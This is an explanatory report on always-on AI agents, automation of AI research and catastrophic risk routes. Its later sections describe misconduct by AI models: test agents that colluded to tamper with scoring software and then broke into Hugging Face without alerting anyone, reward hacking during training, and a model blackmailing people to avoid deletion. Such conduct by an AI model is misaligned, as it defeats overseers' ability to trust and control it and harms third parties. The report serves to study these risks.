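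Steph Soderborg, who works in product strategy, asked Claude for every product problem that large customers had reported in the previous week. It read the relevant channels and, after about 50 minutes, listed 37 issues, of which 23 were still open. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more. If all 15 were genuine, the first list had missed at least 29% of the issues. Claude was evidently able to find them but hadn't looked hard enough. A good employee would have checked before reporting back. Even so, asking twice was little trouble for Soderborg, who estimated that the job would have taken her at least a week.

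In the legal department, Molly Villagra set up a channel where Claude reads marketing material before a lawyer does. Claude flags doubtful statements, helps the marketing staff correct them and calls in a lawyer for any that remain. Todorova says this cut the wait per document from a day or more to 30 minutes. Much of the saving comes from lawyers reading only the flagged statements, which is safe only if Claude rarely misses a statement that a lawyer would have questioned. Todorova doesn't report how often Claude misses one.

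Villagra's channel is also the best example of one of these agents improving at a job. Claude had flagged three points in a newsletter, and a few minutes later, without being asked, it settled one of them by finding the answer in internal documents. Villagra told it to try this every time, and it added the rule to its standing instructions. She then had it review the lawyers' comments each Friday and propose further changes for her to approve. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar arrangement in which Claude suggests improvements to its own stored skills. The agent does improve through these written notes, but in this case a person noticed what had gone well and turned it into a rule.

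Anthropic also says that its internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of the product team's code. Since the announcement uses the word "created", it is safer to read the figure as the share of code written, rather than the share that staff reviewed and merged. The second share could be lower. If Claude wrote 650 of every 1,000 lines, and staff rejected 200 of those but kept everything that people wrote, Claude's share of the merged code would be 450 lines out of 800, or 56%. Neither measure would show who decided what the team should build, which matters more for whether Claude Tag is a tool or a colleague.

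### What journalists found when they tried them

Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer briefly tried a dot around the time of its launch. According to Newsroom America's summary of his account, the dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an e-mail to a lawyer about a new holiday policy and answered his bookkeeper's questions. It also helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton's dot had to find the files it needed, unlike the agents in most benchmarks of paid work. He was more impressed with it than with the other agents he had tried.

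Ortiz had been sceptical of such agents because she had rarely found a use for one. She set up a dot, gave it no further instructions and began to receive observations that "honestly amazed" her. This is better evidence of initiative than any of OpenAI's examples, because it comes from outside the company and she hadn't told the dot what to look for. But it is one person's impression, and she doesn't say how many of its notifications were useless or what the dot failed to notice.

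Most of the early evidence about Duet comes from Anthropic. Clubic reports that Amin Ebrahimi, who employs about 110 people at a restaurant business in Florida, used it for his accounts and customer service while Anthropic was testing it. He told Anthropic that he no longer needs to open a hundred tabs, which suggests that Duet saves him time but doesn't show whether the accounts were right. Anthropic warns that the preview may misread a conversation or misjudge what is urgent, and that it is weaker at personal errands such as booking tickets.

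The table compares the three products with the abilities of a worker. The right-hand column covers only what these journalists reported.

| Ability | What the makers describe | What journalists reported |
|---|---|---|
| Taking initiative | Claude Tag revives stalled discussions; dots and Duet find problems in connected accounts | Ortiz received useful observations from a dot without asking |
| Carrying a role | All three do recurring work, and OpenAI is testing dots for particular business roles | A reporter at Engadget used a dot for weeks but didn't assess its work |
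| Remembering | All three store memories between tasks | Users can't delete one memory from a dot, according to Engadget |
| Improving with experience | Claude Tag adds staff feedback to its instructions; OpenAI says dots learn from feedback | Nothing |
| Checking its own work | Claude Tag found 15 missed issues, but only when someone asked it to check | Nothing |
| Knowing when to ask | Duet asks before four kinds of action; OpenAI says dots have become better at judging when to check in | Nothing on how often they judge correctly |
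| Coordinating | Claude Tag works with everyone in a channel | Newton's dot answered his bookkeeper's questions |
| Answering for a result | Dots and Duet follow up on unfinished work | Nothing |

All three products go beyond a prompt-driven tool, because a user can assign a continuing duty once and the agent will return to it without another request. The case for calling them workers rests mainly on their makers' claims. Some evidence from outside the companies now supports the claim that these agents take initiative, which was scarce in *Agents of Chaos*, but there is much less evidence that they improve at a job or catch their own mistakes. Until an agent can do both, the bookshop owner has to review its work on the March accounts as closely as she did on January's, even if it starts on the right day without a reminder.

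Companies on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan can use dots for free until 13 January 2027. Those that then choose to pay will show that dots are worth the money, but not that dots are workers, since companies also pay for good tools such as spreadsheet programs. A fall in the number of corrections dots need would be better evidence that they are something like workers.

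## Do AI systems already act as colleagues in AI research?

The companies that sell always-on agents also use agents to develop their next models. If AI colleagues exist anywhere, they are probably inside these companies, whose staff get the newest models first and can run thousands of agents at once. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much of their model development AI does.

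### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic divided the work into hundreds of kinds of task, from designing experiments to fixing a broken training run, and rated them on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the bottom level and the top three:

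- AL0: AI plays no part in the task.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI can do large portions of the task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Globaia, which redrew Anthropic's charts, puts the monthly share it led at 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26% from March to August. By August, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. But Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company had measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

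Anthropic used its Claude models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. It then compared a sample of them with ratings by its staff. Claude and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time, whereas two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time. This can happen if staff ratings scatter around a typical answer and Claude usually gives that answer.

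Claude's ratings were within one level of the staff's 97% of the time, but a one-level error can still affect the 26% figure, which depends on the line between AL3 and AL4. Suppose 20 of every 100 tasks belong at AL4 and 70 at AL3. If Claude rates one in ten of those 70 a level too high, the reported AL4 share will be 27% instead of 20%. Such errors could distort the August figure, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise since February unless they became much more common.

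When Claude leads a task, a person still writes the request and approves the result, so a prompt-driven tool could reach AL4 on every task. AL5 requires a system to find the problem itself and finish without anyone's approval, which many human researchers never do. A junior researcher who notices a fault in an experiment, designs a fix and asks her manager to approve it shows more initiative than AL4 requires but less independence than AL5 does. An AI colleague would probably work in much the same way, and the scale has no level for that.

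Epoch's map of AI research, which Globaia reproduces, lists 62 tasks and gives Epoch's best guess of how much of each AI typically handles. By these ratings, AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching training runs. People decide what a company works on, how it divides up its computing power and what it releases, with AI helping them think.

### OpenAI's research intern

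In October 2025, Sam Altman set OpenAI the targets of having an AI that could help with research as capably as an intern does by September 2026, and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met the first target, according to its own measurements. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

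The definition doesn't include initiative, memory or learning, so OpenAI's system would qualify even if it needed just as much direction over time. A firm takes on a human intern partly because it expects her to need less direction by the end of the summer.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. That figure leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and it doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from an hour of help. People who supervise human interns also intervene, so the finding doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but it does mean that researchers often can't hand over a day's work and return only to collect the result.

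By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, and an agent might take all day over something a person could do in an hour, or do a person's week of work in a morning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* therefore interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

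Researchers increasingly used agents to monitor training runs and get technical help. Several teams had held regular sessions where colleagues could ask why an experiment kept failing, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. AI does seem to have taken over some of a colleague's work here, although the colleague had also been answering questions on request. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

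### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would do well if people left more of that judgment to them. It used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. For each paper, an agent received the central question and could not look up the answer. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional credit for experiments. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. The original authors helped set the questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

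One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resembles its training data.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and produced complete manuscripts. The researchers had to fix a fault in OpenClaw, but otherwise gave no technical help during the experiments. Nine of the eleven team members who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

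The papers scored two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were similar to the original authors', but the agents gave up the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

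Each agent could also ask a second AI to review its drafts. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same faults as the human experts. But it listed the fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Both agents could have afforded to start again, since they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

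Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such AI reviews to train better researchers. The experiment can't show whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had themselves already answered the questions in their own way. The team also includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in print that AI can remain a tool. To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and nearly all the same failures appeared. Newer models may do better. Agents already do much better when someone else has defined what a good answer looks like. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results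 of published papers from the original code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. According to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez), Anthropic said in an August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this point. Claude led 26% of the work that same month, which is compatible with Anthropic's assessment because the tasks Claude leads may not be the ones that limit progress.

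METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) reached a different conclusion. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on its index of benchmark scores before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

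Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, thinks the company has already crossed it. Whether it has depends partly on how one reads the policy. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo helps to run, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is too little if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but enough if AI only has to be the main cause.

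The benchmarks may also exaggerate the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Adding other companies' models reduces the speedup to 1.4 times. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in ability with no lasting change of pace. The case for a sustained speedup therefore relies heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

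Outsiders can't check the 80% either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but said the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much". In January, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had already said that almost all such evidence came from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

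Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Staff may have thought mainly of the tasks that AI helps with most. If AI makes 55% of a job 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only about twice as fast.

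The amount of code is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If agents used twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code would be a fourfold increase in work done.

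Even if METR's estimate is right, it doesn't show that Anthropic has AI colleagues, because a good enough tool could double the pace of research while people still decided what to try next. METR found that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

This could change soon. All six forecasters in the AI Futures Project's November update expect an AI with the research judgment of the best people at an AI company to exist at some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They assume that each improvement speeds up the next. Globaia notes that a one-time jump would fit METR's data equally well.

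### Which parts of the job have agents taken over?

Agents clearly meet some of the demands of research work. They complete tasks that would take a person a day or more, and they can work on far more of them in parallel than human staff could. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A researcher who previously would have had to pick one approach to a problem can now try several at once.

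People still mostly choose the problem and judge the result. These tasks correspond closely to two abilities an employer would look for in a worker, taking initiative and checking their own work. An agent that monitors a training run may notice a fault nobody has mentioned, but somebody else decided the run needed monitoring. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment checked their work repeatedly and still couldn't tell that it needed a different approach.

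The rise in Anthropic's index is also weak evidence that agents learn on the job. Anthropic introduced more capable models between February and August, which could explain the rise even if no agent improved with experience.

### Why AI research is an unusual job

AI research suits AI systems better than most jobs do. Nearly all the materials are code, text and numbers that a model can read directly. Software can score many of the results within hours, so agents can quickly revise their work and try again. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing power, whereas a bookkeeper who files a false tax return can't undo it by starting over.

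The staff are also unusually well placed to use agents, because they understand how models fail, can repair the software around them, and can afford to run them. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, several times what it would cost to employ a bookkeeper at the bookshop.

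Supervising agents also takes a lot of work. Anthropic has software screen every action before an agent takes it. In August this software blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion actions, and people review each blocked action within a week. Another system reads the agents' records afterwards and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to human reviewers each week. The bookshop owner would have to rely on whatever checks came with the product.

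In other ways, research is harder than an ordinary job. A bookkeeper rarely has to decide which question is worth six months' work, and she can usually check her accounts against a bank statement, so an agent with poor research judgment might still be a good bookkeeper. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much progress in AI research depends on open-ended questions like those in the NeurIPS papers and how much comes from raising a known score. If most of it comes from raising scores, agents could speed up AI development a great deal before they could write a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

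## How does the form of an AGI change the catastrophic risks?

An AI that can do much of the work of AI research could also do harm on a large scale, and in the worst cases millions of people could die or humanity could permanently lose control of its future. A person could use an AGI to cause such a catastrophe, or the AGI could act against its operators' intentions in ways that nobody can correct. People could also hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose their influence. These routes depend on different properties of the system, so a prompt-driven tool would be much safer than an AI worker for some routes and hardly safer for others.

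### Misuse

Someone who wants to release a disease or shut down a power grid already has a goal and the persistence to pursue it, but usually lacks expertise. Misuse therefore requires only a system that gives capable answers and a way to get past its refusals. A chatbot that takes no actions and has no lasting memory is enough, because the user keeps track of the plan and carries it out.

A tool without memory could be easier to misuse than a worker that has memory. Suppose someone splits a dangerous question into twenty harmless-looking ones and asks each in a new conversation. The tool can't connect them, but a worker that remembers the earlier requests might notice the pattern and refuse. A developer can use other software to look for such patterns across a user's conversations, but not if the user runs the model on their own computer.

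Agents add a different danger because they do the work as well as explain it. A large cyberattack used to need a team of skilled people, any of whom might refuse, make a mistake or go to the police. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI warns organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, and expects attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents. OpenAI also recommends using more AI for defence, and it has a commercial interest in selling that AI, but it had good evidence for the warning because its own agents had just carried out such an attack.

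### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out three conditions that a system would have to meet to be dangerous in this way:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
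- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith worries that power helps with almost any objective. An AI that had to maximise a bookshop's profits would do better if it controlled the bank account, had more computing power and couldn't be switched off. A power-seeking AI would also resist people's efforts to contain it, unlike the contamination from a nuclear meltdown.

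The full argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. Building such systems will become possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Making them safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
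6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5%, an estimate he called "highly-unstable", and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the total is the product of the six. If laws that kept AI a tool halved the probability of the second premise and left the others unchanged, a 10% risk would become 5%.

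A chatbot might have the capability and the awareness, but it doesn't carry out plans, so it falls outside Carlsmith's argument unless people carry them out for it. A tool would reduce the risk of losing control more than it would reduce the other risks, and proposals such as Bengio's Scientist AI mainly address this risk. But Carlsmith's three conditions don't include having a continuing job, learning from experience or finding one's own work, so an agent that someone starts for one long task could meet all three and still be a prompt-driven tool. Whether a system acts or only answers therefore matters more for loss of control than whether it is a tool or a coworker.

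The risk also depends on what a system can access and how closely people watch it. A system can do little without access to real computers, money or people, and its operators can stop it if they notice in time. An AI worker would have standing access to its employer's accounts, and its manager would probably check it less as months passed without trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents already give people less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. The report, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, including autonomous operation.

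### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any AI breaking a rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. For this to happen, people would have to delegate to AI on a large scale, but the systems wouldn't need aims of their own, and each could do exactly what its user wants.

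Even a prompt-driven tool could change a whole market, because people can hand over their judgment while still carrying out the decisions themselves. If most bookshops asked the same model which books to stock, publishers would learn to tailor their books to the model, and books that it undervalued would disappear from the shops. This would happen even though every owner still made the final decision, and one owner who ignored the advice couldn't prevent it.

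People would probably delegate decisions to AI workers faster than to AI tools. With a tool, someone has to ask for advice and act on it, so human time limits how much people can delegate. For example, an official who approves 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day has only two minutes for each. An AI worker that decides and acts alone removes that limit. Governments and employers also listen to people partly because they need people's labour and taxes. If AI workers did most of the work, people could lose that bargaining power even if the AI remained obedient.

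In principle, people could take the decisions back. A shop can ignore the model, and a parliament can require human judges. But people may lose the skill to decide well, and a firm that returns to human decisions may fall behind rivals that keep delegating to AI. This argument is harder to test than the others because there may be no particular moment when convenient delegation becomes a loss of control.

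| Route | What it requires | Chatbot | Agent with one long task | AI worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A capable system and a harmful user | Supplies expertise | Also does much of the work | Could keep an operation running for months, but might recognise a pattern and refuse |
| Loss of control | Goals pursued over many steps, access to real systems, weak oversight | Low risk unless people carry out its plans | Possible during the task | Higher, because it has more time, more access and probably less checking |
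| Gradual loss of influence | Delegation on a large scale | Possible through advice alone | Faster | Fastest, because people drop out of more decisions |

### The Hugging Face incident

The risks in the middle column would be less worrying if a prompt limited what a task agent could do. An agent that stops when its task is done seems unlikely to get out of control. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the best test of this idea so far.

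OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, and turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't help the agent reach the text.

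METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed, from the agents' messages and their written reasoning:

1. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a store of software that the agents shared. It asked for help, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board.
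2. The agents soon worked out how to obtain the hidden text without using the flaw. The instructions ruled this out, and the agents assumed that the scoring software would read their records and fail them.
3. They began several joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scoring software. Some agents also looked for a way into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the hope of learning how the scoring worked.
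4. On 11 July, an agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems and hundreds of others joined the attack.
5. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The problem they were trying to solve didn't exist, because OpenAI's scoring software never checked how an agent had obtained the text. The agents could have passed within hours of setting up the message board.

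### Why the prompt did not limit the agents

The prompt gave the agents a goal and specified the method, but a prompt can't enforce its own restrictions. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. METR found that such reservations rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail the owner of a private dataset. No agent alerted a person, and only a handful considered it.

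An impossible task also has no natural end, so a persistent model keeps trying until it reaches a preset limit. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. A strict limit on time and computing power might have restrained them better than another instruction in the prompt.

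The agents were also influenced by each other's messages. When an agent opened the message board, other agents' requests entered its context window alongside OpenAI's prompt. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents even stopped pursuing the goal in OpenAI's prompt, agreeing to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing because the results would help the others.

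Each of these agents had one task and a limited budget rather than a continuing job, although some budgets were large enough for many days of work. But their joint projects outlasted individual agents because the message board preserved what they had learned. The agent that set up the board later passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent took over much of the coordination. The group had something like a division of labour and the memory of a continuing worker, although nobody had designed it to.

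The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had permission to organise their own work but seldom did. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had no such permission, but they had a definite goal they couldn't reach, and most of them ran on an unusually persistent research model. They showed much initiative in finding ways to pass the test but little in deciding what was worth doing. An employer who tested for initiative by planting a duplicate invoice could entirely miss the kind that goes into reaching a set goal.

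The incident only partly met Carlsmith's conditions. The agents made and carried out plans, and sought passwords and control of computers to improve their score. But their strategic awareness was poor, since they misunderstood how the test worked. The damage was far below $1 trillion, and people regained control. The February judgment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* may therefore still have been right, but the agents came closer to such a loss of control than one might expect from systems taking a test.

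### Was it only a failure of containment?

A more reassuring reading is that the incident was an accident in a badly secured test. OpenAI attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The main model was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when agents ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The agents worked hard to deceive the scoring software, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people.

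Oversight was also poor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 27 June, for example, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it.

Fortune (2026) took this reading too far in July when it reported that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". METR later read the agents' reasoning and found that they often recognised that the attack was not part of their task. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a mistake as harm that a system causes without realising it, so it would not count this as one. It counts an action as misalignment if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent and went ahead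 anyway.

The behaviour began before this test. In May, during training, OpenAI's agents were leaving notes asking one another for missing files. Training sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time, although the website had no such setting. The agent took full control of the computer, changed the time and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Better security would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the model would still have had the tendency to behave this way.

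A learned tendency to get around obstacles is not a lasting aim, though. A model with a lasting aim, such as acquiring access to more computers, would pursue it across many different tasks, including those that didn't call for it. Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two:

- **Different tasks.** Researchers could run the same model on solvable tasks, or let it report that a task is impossible. If the attacks stopped, the original setting would explain most of the behaviour. The 93% figure already points in this direction.
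- **Behaviour after success.** A model that only wanted to pass the test should stop once it had passed. One with a lasting aim might use its remaining time to gain further access.
- **Opportunities to hide.** In an experiment described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the model Kimi K2 Thinking evaded a check on its code in 13% of attempts. Researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It didn't choose a narrower review more often when it had cheated, so they found no sign of a cover-up.
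- **Origins in training.** Developers could find out which rewards had strengthened the behaviour, and whether it disappeared when they removed them.

Such checks have often made alarming behaviour look less sinister. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% after researchers removed an instruction to consider how its situation affected its goals.

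METR could not run most of these checks on the Hugging Face agents. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records. According to The Decoder, METR had called shortly before the agreement for broader independent investigations into whether training had caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further. Even a reassuring result might be unreliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

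The evidence so far fits a tendency to cheat on tests better than it fits a lasting goal. This is somewhat reassuring about permanent loss of control, because a system that cheats only to pass a test has little use for power afterwards. It is less reassuring about accidents, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whichever explanation is right. A hundredfold drop in the rate of such behaviour also helps less if always-on agents come to take a hundred times as many actions.

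### Should people wait for a coworker before they worry?

Catastrophic risks could be near even if an AI coworker is not. Carlsmith's capability condition requires an AI to surpass people only at "some set of tasks" that bring power. An AI could be better than any human at breaking into computers or designing viruses and still be unable to keep a bookshop's accounts. Language models' strengths and weaknesses already differ greatly from people's, and developers may improve the dangerous abilities long before they fix the weaknesses that keep a model from holding a job.

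Some of those weaknesses add to the danger. A good employee with an impossible task would tell her manager, and if she found another company's passwords on the internet, she would probably report them. The agents at OpenAI did neither, although they were skilled enough to break into a company. Better judgment, including about when to ask, would have made them safer and more employable.

Gaps in ability can also make a system easier to stop. An AI that can attack a power station but can't run one still depends on people for its electricity, and permanently disempowering humanity would probably take a wide range of skills. An AI with such gaps therefore seems more likely to cause a serious disaster than to take over. But a criminal can supply the judgment that an agent lacks, and agents with different strengths can work together. People could also gradually lose influence to an AI with gaps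 if they trust it with enough decisions.

The arrival of an AI coworker would also be a late and unreliable sign of danger. An employer may need months to find out whether an AI can hold a job, while a dangerous ability can appear in a prototype that no customer uses, as it did at OpenAI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends studying what AI systems can do, as well as how often and why they use abilities that undermine control. It also matters how quickly people notice a problem. OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the public internet by 26 May and found another on 8 July. The company didn't detect the suspicious activity that led it to discover the attack on Hugging Face until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.
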